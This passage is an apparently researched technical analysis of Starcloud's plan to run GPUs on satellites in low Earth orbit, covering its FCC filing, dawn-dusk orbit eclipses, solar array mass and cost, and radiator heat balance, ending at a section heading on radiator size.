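# How Starcloud plans to power, cool and protect GPUs in orbit

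## Starcloud's satellites and the conditions in low Earth orbit

Starcloud, a US company based in Redmond, Washington, wants to run AI data-center chips on satellites. Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded it in 2024 as Lumen Orbit and renamed it in 2025. Its satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where they would generate electricity from sunlight and shed their heat into space. The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations in parallel and run most AI work. The company's first satellite, launched in November 2025, carried an Nvidia H100 GPU.

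Starcloud (2026) announced in March that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. In August it raised another $250 million at a $2.3 billion valuation, as Deutscher reported in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026).

Starcloud's central claim is that orbit will become the most cost-effective place to supply computing within this decade. It made this argument when it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, for permission to fly up to 88,000 satellites (Starcloud, 2026). Whether it is right depends mostly on how much a satellite weighs relative to the power it supplies, how long it keeps working and what a launch costs.

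### What a GPU server needs, and what orbit changes

A GPU server needs steady electricity, a way to get rid of heat, and few enough errors that users can trust its results, whether it is on Earth or in orbit. Supplying steady electricity is easier in orbit in some respects, but removing heat and limiting errors are harder.

A kilowatt (kW) measures the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the amount a 1 kW machine uses in an hour. Engineers size satellites in kilowatts, but power companies sell electricity in kilowatt-hours, so comparing costs means converting one into the other. Starcloud wants to mass-produce 200 kW satellites, and its *Satellite Space Station Authorizations*, a technical form for the FCC, gives an operating life of five years. Running continuously for that long, one satellite would use 8.76 million kWh. Starcloud's founding white paper,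 *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), puts the average US wholesale price at $0.045 per kWh. At that price, the same electricity would cost about $394,000 on the ground. Free sunlight can save an operator roughly that much per satellite. The extra cost of building and launching the satellite has to stay below that amount unless orbit saves money in other ways.

Sunlight is stronger above the atmosphere than on the ground, and no weather interrupts it. But a satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles Earth about every hour and a half, and its solar panels produce nothing while it passes through Earth's shadow. Starcloud plans to use a dawn-dusk orbit instead, which follows the line between day and night. The plane of this orbit turns once a year, in step with Earth's path around the Sun, so the satellite stays in sunlight almost all the time. Feilden and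 colleagues estimate that this nearly doubles the average power compared with orbits that have a day and a night.

Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, another part of the FCC application, describes small batteries that power the satellite's essential systems during "rare eclipses". The batteries are not connected to the computing payload, which takes its power straight from the solar panels through voltage regulators. The GPUs would therefore stop whenever the satellite entered shadow. This design saves a great deal of battery weight but loses some computing time.

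A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. On Earth, fans or chilled water carry that heat away, eventually to the outside air. A vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite needs a large panel, called a radiator, to emit it as infrared light (thermal radiation). Starcloud's design pumps a liquid around a cooling circuit at less than two atmospheres of pressure. A satellite that generates 200 kW has to shed close to 200 kW of heat for as long as it runs, so larger solar panels require a larger radiator. Even though space is very cold, the satellite can lose heat only as fast as the radiator's area and temperature allow.

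Ionizing radiation consists of fast protons, heavier ions and electrons that can disturb or damage chips. The atmosphere and Earth's magnetic field stop most of it before it reaches a data center on the ground, but satellites orbit above the atmosphere. Damage can build up slowly as particles deposit energy in a chip, and engineers call the total deposited over the chip's life the total ionizing dose. A single particle can also cause an immediate fault, called a single-event effect, which can be anything from a flipped bit to a destroyed circuit. A flipped bit can lead to silent data corruption, a wrong result that the hardware does not report as an error. A technician can replace a failing server on the ground, but Starcloud's FCC application includes no repair visits to its satellites.

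These needs are best met at different altitudes. Starcloud told the FCC that it chose 600 to 850 km after weighing average sunlight, ionizing radiation, drag from the thin upper atmosphere and ease of launch.

### The satellites, flown and planned

Starcloud has flown one satellite and describes three more generations. The table lists them with their mass per kilowatt, which is a satellite's mass divided by the electrical power it supplies. Customers pay for launches by weight, so mass per kilowatt strongly affects the cost of computing in orbit.

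| Satellite | Power | Mass | Mass per kilowatt | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | about 1 kW | 60 kg | about 60 kg/kW | Launched November 2025 |
| Starcloud-2 | 8 kW each | – | – | Two on shared flights in 2027; earlier target October 2026 |
| Starcloud-3 | 200 kW | about 3 tonnes | about 15 kg/kW | In development |
| Starcloud-4 | – | – | – | Long-term plan |

Starcloud-1 carried a single H100, on which the company ran and trained AI models. Its successor, Starcloud-2, is the first meant for paying customers. Its launch has slipped from 2026 to 2027. In March 2026 the company promised a launch "later this year", and Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite* (2026) gave October. By August, Starcloud had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on 2027 flights shared with other customers' satellites, according to Dina's *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital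 AI data centres* (2026). Press reports through late November 2026 mention no further change to that schedule. Starcloud also plans to send a computing payload to lunar orbit in 2028 aboard a spacecraft built by Firefly, as Boyle reported in *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (2026).

Starcloud's description of Starcloud-2 has changed, as has its date. In March, the company promised one satellite that would generate 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1, or about 100 kW. It has since booked two satellites that together supply 16 kW. Either the design shrank or the March figure referred to something else, and Starcloud has not explained the difference in its announcements.

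Starcloud's business depends on Starcloud-3, which is designed to supply 200 kW from about 3 tonnes, or 15 kg/kW. The white paper puts one rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers at 120 kW, so the satellite would power fewer than two racks. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes that the design assumes the low launch prices expected of Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket. Starcloud (2026) reported in August that it was setting up production lines for the satellite in a 100,000-square-foot factory in Woodinville, Washington. Starcloud-3 would be some 200 times as powerful as anything Starcloud has flown, with a quarter of the mass per kilowatt. Larger satellites tend to do better on this measure because some equipment need not grow in proportion to power. Still, 15 kg/kW is a design target, and the Starcloud-2 flights will test the hardware at only a twenty-fifth of the power.

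The plans for Starcloud-4 are much vaguer. Deutscher describes a cylinder that holds container-shaped modules of liquid-cooled servers, attached to a solar array of 2.5 square miles. That figure may be a mistake for 2.5 miles (4 km) on each side, the size given in the 2024 white paper.

### From one large structure to 88,000 satellites

The design in that white paper was quite different from the present plan. Feilden and colleagues proposed a single data center of 5 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is a million kilowatts), with solar panels and radiators spread over a square about 4 km by 4 km. Computing containers of up to 100 tonnes, each filling one heavy rocket, would dock with a central spine through a single port for power, data and coolant. Each container would hold about 300 racks and draw roughly 40 megawatts (MW), or 40,000 kilowatts, so 5 GW would take 125 launches for the containers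 alone. The white paper's estimate of fewer than 100 is based on future racks that fit more power into the same space. The panels and radiators would need about as many launches again.

Feilden and colleagues wanted to build one enormous object because it would train AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Thousands of GPUs share the job and must constantly exchange intermediate results, so delays between them hold up the whole run. For this reason, they wanted all the containers within a few hundred meters of each other. Inference, which means running a model after its training, is far less sensitive to these delays because each request can go to a single server or a small group of them, and the next request can go somewhere else.

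That kind of work suits separate satellites, and by February 2026 Starcloud had moved towards it. Its FCC application stresses "large-scale AI inference" for billions of users, although it still lists training among the system's purposes. Dina reports that Starcloud-2 will run inference for customers that include US government agencies, while Deutscher mentions both inference and training. Small training jobs can run on one satellite, but the application does not provide for the tightly packed cluster that the white paper described as necessary for the largest models. The debris report rules out flying close to other spacecraft, and Starcloud would seek separate permission for any later system that needed to do so.

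The change removes some of the hardest engineering. Nobody has to assemble kilometers of structure in orbit, the company can start earning with its first few satellites, and losing one satellite removes 200 kW of capacity instead of endangering the whole system. But some of the white paper's arguments for low cost apply only to large objects. The clearest case is shielding. Feilden and colleagues explain that the mass of a container's shielding grows with its surface area, while the number of chips inside grows with its volume, so a big container needs less shielding per chip. A satellite with power for fewer than two racks loses most of that advantage. Every satellite also needs its own propulsion, steering and laser links.

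The planned working life is also shorter. The white paper's structure was meant to last at least 10 years, with replacement containers keeping the computers up to date, and its cost comparison spread the expense over a decade. The satellites in the FCC filing have a five-year life and no replaceable parts. To keep 88,000 of them in service, Starcloud would have to launch 17,600 a year, or about 48 a day. At 3 tonnes each, the replacements would total 52,800 tonnes a year.

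### What Starcloud has asked the FCC to approve

The application covers sun-synchronous orbits, which keep the same angle to the Sun throughout the year. The satellites would cross the equator at about 06:00 local time, an arrangement called dawn-dusk. They would occupy shells up to 50 km thick at altitudes between 600 and 850 km. Each orbit would take about 97 minutes at the lowest altitude and 102 minutes at the highest. The orbits would be tilted 97.8 to 98.8 degrees to the equator, so the satellites would pass near both poles. Data would travel by laser to other companies' networks, such as SpaceX's Starlink, and from there to the ground. Starcloud wants its own radio link only as a backup for controlling the satellites.

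The figure of 88,000 satellites is a maximum and does not commit Starcloud to a timetable. FCC rules normally require an operator to deploy half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine. In its *Waiver Requests*, Starcloud asks to be excused from those deadlines, arguing that its light use of radio would not shut anyone else out. It also cites $13.1 billion in letters of interest from large cloud companies, which do not oblige those companies to buy anything.

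If all 88,000 satellites were Starcloud-3s, they would supply 17.6 GW, slightly less than the company's stated goal of 20 GW. Each would have to supply about 227 kW to reach that goal. The gap is small enough that rounding, or a somewhat larger later model, could explain it.

The FCC accepted Starcloud's application for filing on March 13, 2026, which opened its review, but Starcloud did not yet have a license in late November. On November 25, the agency approved up to 1 million data-center satellites for SpaceX and called this the first US authorization for such a constellation, as Riley reported in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (2026). The FCC found SpaceX's plan for avoiding orbital debris sufficient only below 600 km and required a final plan before any satellite goes higher. This condition is directly relevant to Starcloud because its planned range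 of altitudes starts at 600 km.

Air drag pulls dead satellites down more slowly at higher altitudes, where there is less air. Starcloud calculates that a satellite that failed at 850 km would take 16.2 years to fall. The FCC requires satellites to leave orbit within five years of the end of their mission, and Starcloud plans to comply by steering them down with their own engines. It promises the FCC at least a 99% chance of success for each satellite and aims for better than 99.9%. In each full generation of 88,000 satellites, a 99% success rate would leave 880 drifting down unpowered, compared with 88 at 99.9%.

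### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether Starcloud's plan can work and be profitable. Design calculations can establish that physics allows a satellite of a given size to power and cool its chips, but not that anyone can build it at the intended weight or keep it running for five years. Particle beam tests expose a chip to a measured dose in hours and show how it fails, but they cannot reproduce years in orbit while the rest of the satellite ages. Starcloud-1 carried an H100 into orbit, but one GPU is too small a sample to establish a failure rate, and a satellite of about 1 kW does not test a 200 kW radiator. Starcloud's cost projections set out what would have to be true for orbit to be cheaper, though the company chose the inputs and is raising money on the basis of the results. Independent cost models can vary those inputs to find which ones matter most, but they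 also depend on assumptions about future launch prices and the mass of satellites that do not exist. Feilden and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that "multiple in-orbit demonstrations" had to come before any scaling up, to learn how long electronics last in orbit, and Starcloud has so far flown one.

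## The calculation behind near-continuous solar power

A solar array's annual energy output depends on how long it is in sunlight, how strong that sunlight is, and how much of it the cells turn into electricity. Starcloud's orbit helps with the first two. The company's figures are weaker on the third, which depends on cells that have to be light, cheap and durable at the same time.

### Why the orbit keeps facing the Sun

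An orbit normally keeps the same orientation relative to the stars while Earth travels around the Sun. A plane that faced the Sun in March would be edge-on to it by June, and the satellite would cross Earth's shadow on every lap. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids this because Earth is not a perfect sphere. Its rotation makes it bulge, so its radius is about 21 km larger at the equator than at the poles. The extra mass pulls unevenly on a satellite in a tilted orbit, and over many laps this swings the whole plane slowly around Earth's axis, much as a leaning top swings around the vertical. Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, give the rate:

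rate = −(3/2) × n × J₂ × (R/a)² × cos i

Here n is the satellite's angular speed, J₂ (about 0.00108) measures Earth's bulge, R is Earth's radius, a is the radius of the orbit and i is its tilt to the equator. The orbital plane has to turn 0.9856° a day to complete a full circle in a year. At 600 km, the factor multiplying cos i has a magnitude of about 7.27° a day, so cos i must be −0.1355 and the tilt 97.8°, the lowest in Starcloud's filing. Each altitude has exactly one tilt that works, and a tilt of more than 90° means the satellite travels slightly against Earth's rotation.

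The operator can still choose which way the orbital plane faces. A satellite that crosses the equator at noon and midnight local time passes over the middle of the night side on every orbit. Starcloud chose a 06:00 crossing, which turns the plane roughly face-on to the Sun.

### When eclipses still occur

The orbital plane follows only the Sun's average position. Earth's equatorial bulge can turn the plane only east or west, but the Sun also moves 23.4° north and south of the equator over the year because Earth's axis is tilted. The orbit is also tilted about 8° from the poles. Around one solstice these two angles add up, so sunlight hits the plane more than 30° from perpendicular and the satellite spends part of each orbit in Earth's shadow.

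Cooper and Nikas ran the altitudes in Starcloud's application through their model. The two angles in the table follow from the same equations.

| | 600 km | 850 km |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight's largest angle from face-on | 31° | 32° |
| Largest angle without an eclipse | 24° | 28° |
| Days a year with eclipses | 92 | 68 |
| Longest eclipse | 20.7 min | 16.0 min |
| Time in shadow per year | 379 hours | 204 hours |
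| Share of the year in sunlight | 95.7% | 97.7% |

If the satellites cross the equator northbound at 06:00, the eclipse season at 600 km runs from about early November to early February. If they cross southbound at that hour, it falls around the June solstice.

Observations from two satellites support these figures. PROBA-2, a European solar observatory at 725 km, has about 80 days of eclipses between November and January, lasting up to 18 minutes. NASA's IRIS, at 620 to 670 km, is free of eclipses only from February to October. The model reproduces both seasons to within a few days. Two recent analyses of orbital computing leave these eclipses out. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) puts the longest eclipse in a 600 km dawn-dusk orbit at about zero, and *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) assumes continuous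 sunlight at 1,000 km. A dawn-dusk orbit can avoid eclipses all year only above about 1,400 km, where satellites would encounter far more ionizing radiation.

The eclipses all come in one season, though Starcloud's description of them as "rare" in its debris report is fair as a yearly average. At the solstice, a satellite at 600 km would spend 21% of each orbit in shadow, or about five hours a day. Since the whole constellation has the same nominal crossing time, roughly a fifth of the satellites at that altitude would be in shadow at any moment. Starcloud would have to sell less computing in that season or keep spare capacity for it.

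The orbit has a fairly comfortable margin for error. At 600 km, its plane can be about 8° to either side of the ideal line, equivalent to a half-hour shift in crossing time, before the satellite spends more than 5% of the year in shadow.

### What battery the eclipses imply

Running 200 kW through a 20.7-minute eclipse takes 69 kWh. Turyshev calculates battery mass by dividing the energy needed by the usable energy per kilogram at the end of the battery's life. He assumes a new battery stores 150 to 265 watt-hours per kilogram and keeps 70 to 90% of that capacity at the end of its life, and that an operator can use 30 to 80% of the capacity without wearing the battery out too soon. By this calculation, Starcloud-3 would need between 360 kg and 2.2 tonnes of batteries. The satellite's target mass is about 3 tonnes.

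The lower half of that range looks more realistic. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit goes through about 25,000 eclipses in five years, while one in Starcloud's orbit at 600 km would go through about 6,900, so its battery could discharge more deeply each time. But the solar array would also have to recharge the battery while powering the GPUs. By Turyshev's energy balance, that requires an array about 30% larger at the solstice. Starcloud's decision to leave the GPUs off the battery makes sense because losing 4.3% of the year's computing time costs less than carrying the battery and the extra array.

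The essential systems need much less. For each kilowatt they draw, the battery has to weigh roughly 2 to 11 kg.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to restart the GPUs after each eclipse. At 600 km, they would lose power about 1,370 times a year. If a server took five minutes to start up and reload its model, the satellite would lose another 114 hours a year, nearly a third of the time it spends in eclipse. The satellite would also have to save work in progress or move it to another satellite before each shutdown.

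### Does an array in space yield five times the energy?

Feilden and colleagues compare solar arrays by capacity factor, which is the energy a plant produces in a year divided by what it would produce at full power all year. They put it above 95% in orbit and at 24% for the median US solar farm. Sunlight in orbit is also about 40% stronger at its peak than on the ground. Dividing 95% by 24% gives 3.96, and multiplying by 1.4 gives 5.5, which is consistent with their claim that an array in orbit produces "over 5 times" as much energy as the same array on Earth.

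The inputs are sound. The 95% capacity factor in orbit is just achievable at 600 km, though the claim that the seasons have no effect is wrong. The 24% capacity factor on the ground matches the median that Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, found for large solar plants, which ranged from 6 to 36%. Manufacturers rate panels for the ground under sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter. Sunlight in space provides 1,361, so the gain in peak power is closer to 36% than 40%.

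The choice of site on Earth matters more. In the laboratory's newer edition, Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar*, report regional averages from 17% in the least sunny parts of the country to 31% in the sunniest. Mounting makes a difference too. Panels that turn during the day to follow the Sun from east to west add about five percentage points over panels on fixed frames, and more where there is more sun. In 2024, 99% of new projects used them. A company choosing where to power a data center would compare orbit with tracking panels in a place such as California or the desert Southwest. The white paper's own method then gives these ratios:

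| Plant on the ground | Capacity factor | Energy from the same array in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Least sunny US regions | 17% | 7.8 times |
| White paper's median | 24% | 5.5 times |
| Sunniest US regions | 31% | 4.3 times |
| Best single US plant | 37% | 3.6 times |

Two further corrections have opposite effects. The first favors orbit. Berkeley Lab measures output against the rating of a plant's inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current. Developers install more panels than the inverters can handle at full sun. In 2023 they installed 1.28 watts of panel per watt of inverter, so each watt of panel produces less on the ground than the capacity factor suggests. The second correction favors the ground, because the ground figures already include losses from heat and power conversion, while the white paper's 95% does not. Based on figures from Gaalema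 and colleagues, a silicon cell that converts 20% of sunlight at 25°C converts 15.5% at 85°C. Turyshev expects 5 to 12% of the power to be lost in conversion and wiring. Together, these corrections could lower the ratios by up to 13% or raise them by up to 22%.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) independently estimates that the advantage over a good site on Earth is roughly three to five times, which agrees with the lower rows of the table. So "over five times" is reasonable for a typical US plant but generous for the plants a data-center company would build.

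These figures cover one year, and the comparison changes over a panel's lifetime. Seel and colleagues assume that a new ground plant works for 35 years, and they find that output falls by about 1.6% a year. Over that period, a ground panel delivers about 27 times its first-year energy. A panel in orbit with 5.5 times the yearly output but a five-year life delivers 27.5 times the ground panel's first-year energy, which is about the same. It delivers less than a ground panel in the sunniest regions. The white paper's structure would have lasted ten years and doubled the orbital total, but Starcloud has since moved to satellites that last five.

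The ratio doesn't account for when power is available, which favors orbit because a solar farm on the ground needs storage or another source of power at night. Seel and colleagues found that batteries added $36 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from new US solar plants in 2024, before tax credits. Those batteries typically ran for only about three hours.

### How large the array has to be

Feilden and colleagues size their 5 GW array at about 4 km by 4 km, using silicon cells that are 22% efficient when new and cover 90% of the surface. Elsewhere in the white paper they take sunlight as 1,366 watts per square meter. The output should therefore be:

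1,366 × 0.22 × 0.90 ≈ 270 watts per square meter

Over 16 million square meters, that makes 4.3 GW. A 5 GW array would need sides of 4.3 km. The error is small, and "approximately" may be meant to cover it, but the figure also excludes ageing and conversion losses. Turyshev expects an array to retain 75 to 95% of its output at the end of a mission, which would leave 3.2 to 4.1 GW. One of the white paper's illustrations also appears to fit the radiators into the same square, which would leave less room for cells.

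The same calculation for a 200 kW satellite gives about 740 square meters, a square with sides of 27 m. The array has to start larger if the chips are to receive 200 kW at the end of the satellite's life. With Turyshev's ranges for ageing and conversion losses, the required area is between 820 and 1,120 square meters. His reference design needs 5,640 square meters for each megawatt that reaches the computers, which scales to about 1,130 square meters for 200 kW.

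The cost depends on how much the solar array weighs and how expensive it is to make. Its area by itself is not a serious obstacle.

### How much the array weighs

The white paper calls for silicon cells less than 25 micrometers thick, about a third the width of a human hair, that produce more than 1,000 watts per kilogram. Feilden and colleagues cite the website of Solestial, a US company that develops silicon cells for space, for this figure. At 1,000 watts per kilogram, cells producing 200 kW would weigh 200 kg.

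That figure is plausible for the cells and their backing alone. Gaalema and colleagues list the masses of the parts of a similar sheet, which has 50 micrometers of silicon and a very thin second light-absorbing layer. The cells weigh 0.12 kg per square meter, the plastic film under them 0.05 kg, and the wiring and sealant 0.15 kg. At the white paper's 270 watts per square meter, this sheet would produce about 840 watts per kilogram. Halving the silicon would save about 0.06 kg per square meter and raise the output to just over 1,000 watts per kilogram. Thinning the silicon further would help little because most of the remaining mass would be in the other layers.

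A working array also needs booms or frames to hold it flat, a mechanism to open it, cables and usually a protective cover. The next table compares the weight of complete 200 kW arrays at different levels of performance with that of the white paper's cells. The survey figures come from Turyshev and the others from Gaalema and colleagues.

| Array | Watts per kilogram | Mass for 200 kW |
|---|---|---|
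| White paper's thin cells, without structure | above 1,000 | under 0.2 tonnes |
| Gaalema and colleagues' proposed design | about 500 | 0.4 tonnes |
| Best in a survey of spacecraft arrays | 165 | 1.2 tonnes |
| Roll-out array on the International Space Station | 61.5 | 3.3 tonnes |
| Starlink V3 satellite (estimate) | 50 | 4 tonnes |
| Lowest in the survey | 30 | 6.7 tonnes |

The solar panels alone would exceed Starcloud-3's target mass if they were as heavy per watt as the space station's. Even the best arrays in the survey would take up 40% of that mass. The proposed 500-watt design saves mass partly by mounting the cells directly on the radiator, so that one structure supports both, but nobody has built it. To reach 15 kg/kW, Starcloud needs a complete array several times lighter per watt than the space station's, and the mass of a thin cell is weak evidence of whether it can make one.

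### What the array costs

Feilden and colleagues price solar cells at $0.03 per watt, based on the mass market for ordinary silicon cells, of which manufacturers supplied more than 300 GW in 2023. But their design also assumes the low mass of thin cells, which factories make in far smaller quantities. The white paper gives no price for thin cells and no evidence that they will cost as little as ordinary ones.

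Bare cells also account for only a small part of a power plant's cost, even on the ground. Seel and colleagues put the installed cost of US solar plants at $1.22 per watt of panel in 2024, about 40 times the white paper's cell price. For space, Gaalema and colleagues estimate $10 to $30 per watt for arrays like those on Starlink V3, falling to $5 to $20 in future. Their estimate for the station's roll-out arrays is $50 to $100. They describe these numbers as very rough, but the gap between them and the white paper's price is too wide for that to explain. The cells for a 200 kW satellite would cost $6,000 at the white paper's price, while a complete array at $10 per watt would cost $2 million.

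Such a satellite can save $394,000 on electricity over five years, or just under $2 per watt, which has to cover both the array and its launch. This saving is well under half the lowest future price Gaalema and colleagues give for a space array.

### How fast the cells age

Ionizing radiation knocks atoms out of place in a solar cell. The resulting defects trap some of the charge that sunlight releases, so the cell produces less current each year. Conventional arrays protect the cells with thin glass, but glass is heavy. The white paper proposes omitting the glass because thin silicon can recover through annealing, in which enough warmth lets the displaced atoms move back and the defects disappear.

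Feilden and colleagues, citing a report in NASA's archive, write that good cell selection and array design have kept losses to 0.15% a year. At that rate, an array would lose less than 1% in five years. Turyshev estimates losses of 5 to 25% over a whole mission, depending on the orbit, the ionizing radiation and the mission's length. Solar farms on the ground lose about 1.6% a year, ten times the rate Feilden and colleagues cite, but that figure includes losses from dirt and broken equipment as well as ageing cells.

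The heat needed for annealing also makes the cells produce less electricity. The white paper says only that annealing works at "moderate temperatures". If the cells had to stay at 85°C, the drop in efficiency that Gaalema and colleagues describe would cut output by more than a fifth compared with cells at 25°C, and the array for 200 kW would grow from 740 to about 950 square meters. Keeping the cells cool would avoid that loss but might let the damage build up.

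Slow ageing matters less to Starcloud than low mass or low price. An array that lost 25% of its output over its life would have to start a third larger to compensate, while one with the space station's mass per watt would be 16 times heavier than the white paper's cells. The most useful evidence would be several years of measured output from thin, uncovered silicon cells at 600 to 850 km, but the white paper includes none.

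### Carrying the power to the chips

The white paper proposes carrying power from the panels to the computers as high-voltage direct current. Power equals voltage times current, so delivering 200 kW takes 2,000 amperes at 100 volts but only 200 amperes at 1,000 volts. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss in the same wire by a factor of 100, or allows a much thinner and lighter wire for the same loss.

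But GPUs run at around one volt, so converters have to lower the voltage in stages. Higher voltages require more complex converters and better insulation. Feilden and colleagues describe this trade-off without choosing a voltage. At Turyshev's conversion efficiencies of 88 to 95%, a 200 kW array would deliver 176 to 190 kW, and the radiator would also have to shed the other 10 to 24 kW as heat.

The move to small satellites has made power easier to distribute. At 1,000 volts, the 5 GW structure would have had to carry 5 million amperes, some of it over kilometers. A 200 kW satellite sends its power only a few tens of meters. Gaalema and colleagues would shorten the distance further by putting a computer module, supplied at 10 to 50 volts, behind each solar panel.

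### Opening, pointing and steering a large array

An array of 740 square meters has to fit inside a rocket. The white paper lists three ways to pack it: folding it like an accordion, rolling it up, or using a set of frames that open out. All three have flown, but at smaller sizes. One of the space station's roll-out arrays produces 28 kW, so Starcloud-3 would need the equivalent of seven. Based on packing densities from Gaalema and colleagues, 200 kW of array would take up about 5 cubic meters in the station's design and 13 in Starlink's, for which the density is an estimate. No one will visit the satellite to make repairs, so a boom that jams during deployment could permanently cut much of its power.

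Once open, the array has to face the Sun. A panel 10° off loses only 1.5% of its light, but one fixed in the plane of the orbit would lose 14% at the worst solstice and about 5% over the year. To reach the white paper's output, the satellite has to follow the Sun's seasonal movement by turning either its panels or its whole body.

Solar arrays quickly become harder to turn as they grow. Doubling the sides of a flat array quadruples its mass and increases its resistance to turning 16-fold. Small forces also act on the array constantly. Earth's gravity pulls slightly harder on the lower end than on the upper end. Sunlight pushes on 740 square meters with a force of about 3 millinewtons, the weight of a third of a gram. If that push is off-center, it slowly rotates the satellite, and spinning wheels or thrusters have to correct the rotation.

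*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), from a group at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes using these forces instead of resisting them. Its design is a chain of small computing nodes along a vertical tether. The difference in gravity between the two ends keeps the chain taut, and the pressure of sunlight turns panels set in a shallow V back towards the Sun. The group argues that long rigid arms need active control and probably propellant. In 2024, Feilden and colleagues acknowledged that keeping their own arrays controllable would take "novel solutions", which Starcloud was still developing.

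The satellite also needs propellant to make up for speed lost to drag, and it needs more at 600 km than at 850 km. For most of the year, a large Sun-facing array in a dawn-dusk orbit meets little drag because it moves nearly edge-on through the thin upper air. At the solstice when eclipses occur, though, an array that follows the Sun tilts about 31° out of the orbital plane. Twice per orbit, it then presents just over half its area to the air ahead, about 380 square meters for Starcloud-3.

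## The calculation behind cooling by thermal radiation

In principle, a 200 kW satellite can shed its heat with a radiator about half the size of its solar array. Making the radiator light enough is harder, because Starcloud-3's target of 15 kg/kW also covers the array, the computers and everything else on board.

### From the chip to the radiator

Heat flows only from warmer places to colder ones, so each stage on the way to the radiator has to be cooler than the one before. Heat leaves the silicon through the chip's packaging and enters a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels for liquid. The liquid warms as it passes through, and pumps push it on to the radiator. There the heat spreads across the panel and leaves from its surface, while the cooled liquid returns to the chips. Turyshev adds up the temperature differences along the way:

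chip temperature = radiator temperature + drops across the packaging, cold plate, coolant loop and radiator panel

A chip has a maximum operating temperature, so every degree lost between the chip and the radiator makes the radiator colder, and a colder radiator has to be larger. Much of this temperature drop occurs close to the chip. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's latest generation, run at 85 to 90°C when their coolant arrives at 45°C.

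Pumping takes little power. Water that warms by 10°C must flow at about 4.8 kg per second to carry 200 kW of heat. In Turyshev's formula, pump power is the volume of water pumped per second times the pressure drop, divided by the pump's efficiency. With a pressure drop of one atmosphere and an efficiency of 50%, the pumps would use about 1 kW, or 0.5% of the satellite's power. Forethought reports that Google and Meta, which have some of the most efficient data centers on Earth, use 7 to 10% of their electricity for cooling.

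Feilden and colleagues would reduce the flow further by letting the liquid boil at the hot end and condense at the cold end, because boiling absorbs far more heat per kilogram than warming does. Turyshev warns that such a system is more complex and makes faults harder to manage.

Fans don't work in a vacuum, so server parts without cold plates need another form of cooling. The white paper suggests filling the computer's container with an inert gas or submerging the electronics in coolant. Newer servers may need neither. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says Rubin servers cool every chip and networking component with liquid and have no fans. Starcloud's chief executive, Johnston, told SpaceNews that the company is working with Nvidia on a version for space (*Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*).

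### How much heat a panel emits

Every surface emits thermal radiation, and a hot surface emits much more than a cool one. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

power per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the surface's emissivity, the fraction of the ideal thermal radiation that it emits. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a radiator that is 10% hotter in kelvins emits 46% more.

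Feilden and colleagues apply the law to a white panel with an emissivity of 0.92. Coolant enters it at 35°C and leaves at 5°C, so they take an average of 20°C, or 293.15 kelvins:

0.92 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 293.15⁴ ≈ 385 watts per square meter

The panel emits from both faces, which doubles the figure to 770 watts, but it also absorbs heat. In the white paper's design, the radiators are in line with the solar array, so one face is always in sunlight. Its white surface has an absorptivity of 0.09, so it absorbs 9% of the sunlight, or 123 watts per square meter. Feilden and colleagues add 14 watts of heat from Earth, which leaves a net output of 633 watts.

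The figure for Earth is too low. Earth heats a satellite both with the sunlight it reflects and with its own infrared light. The white paper adds these together and multiplies the total by the absorptivity for sunlight and by a view factor of 0.25, which describes how much of the panel's outlook Earth fills:

0.09 × 0.25 × (410 + 233) ≈ 14 watts per square meter

White paint reflects most visible light but absorbs nearly all infrared. A surface absorbs as readily as it emits at any given wavelength, and Earth's infrared is close in wavelength to what the radiator emits. The panel therefore absorbs about 92% of Earth's infrared, not the 9% used in the white paper's formula. Turyshev's heat balance correctly uses the emissivity for this term. Forethought's thermal appendix repeats the white paper's formula, so its results are also somewhat too favorable.

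Feilden and colleagues count Earth's heat on only one face of the panel. But in a dawn-dusk orbit, a panel that faces the Sun is edge-on to Earth, so each face receives heat from part of the planet. At 600 km, the view factor for each face is 0.25, the value the white paper uses. The table shows both corrections, in watts per square meter of panel.

| | White paper | Corrected, one face sees Earth | Corrected, both faces see Earth |
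|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted by both faces | 770 | 770 | 770 |
| Absorbed from the Sun | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| Absorbed from sunlight reflected by Earth | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Absorbed from Earth's infrared | 5 | 54 | 107 |
| Net output | 633 | 585 | 522 |
| Panel needed for 200 kW | 316 m² | 342 m² | 383 m² |

The last column is the most realistic for the lowest altitude in Starcloud's plan, though slightly pessimistic. The panel's shaded face points towards Earth's night side, which reflects almost no sunlight, and leaving out reflected sunlight on that face raises the net output to about 531 watts. Gaalema and colleagues use a lower value for Earth's infrared, equivalent to about 34 watts per square meter on one face at 600 km. With their value, the last column would be about 560 watts.

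### The size and direction of the radiator

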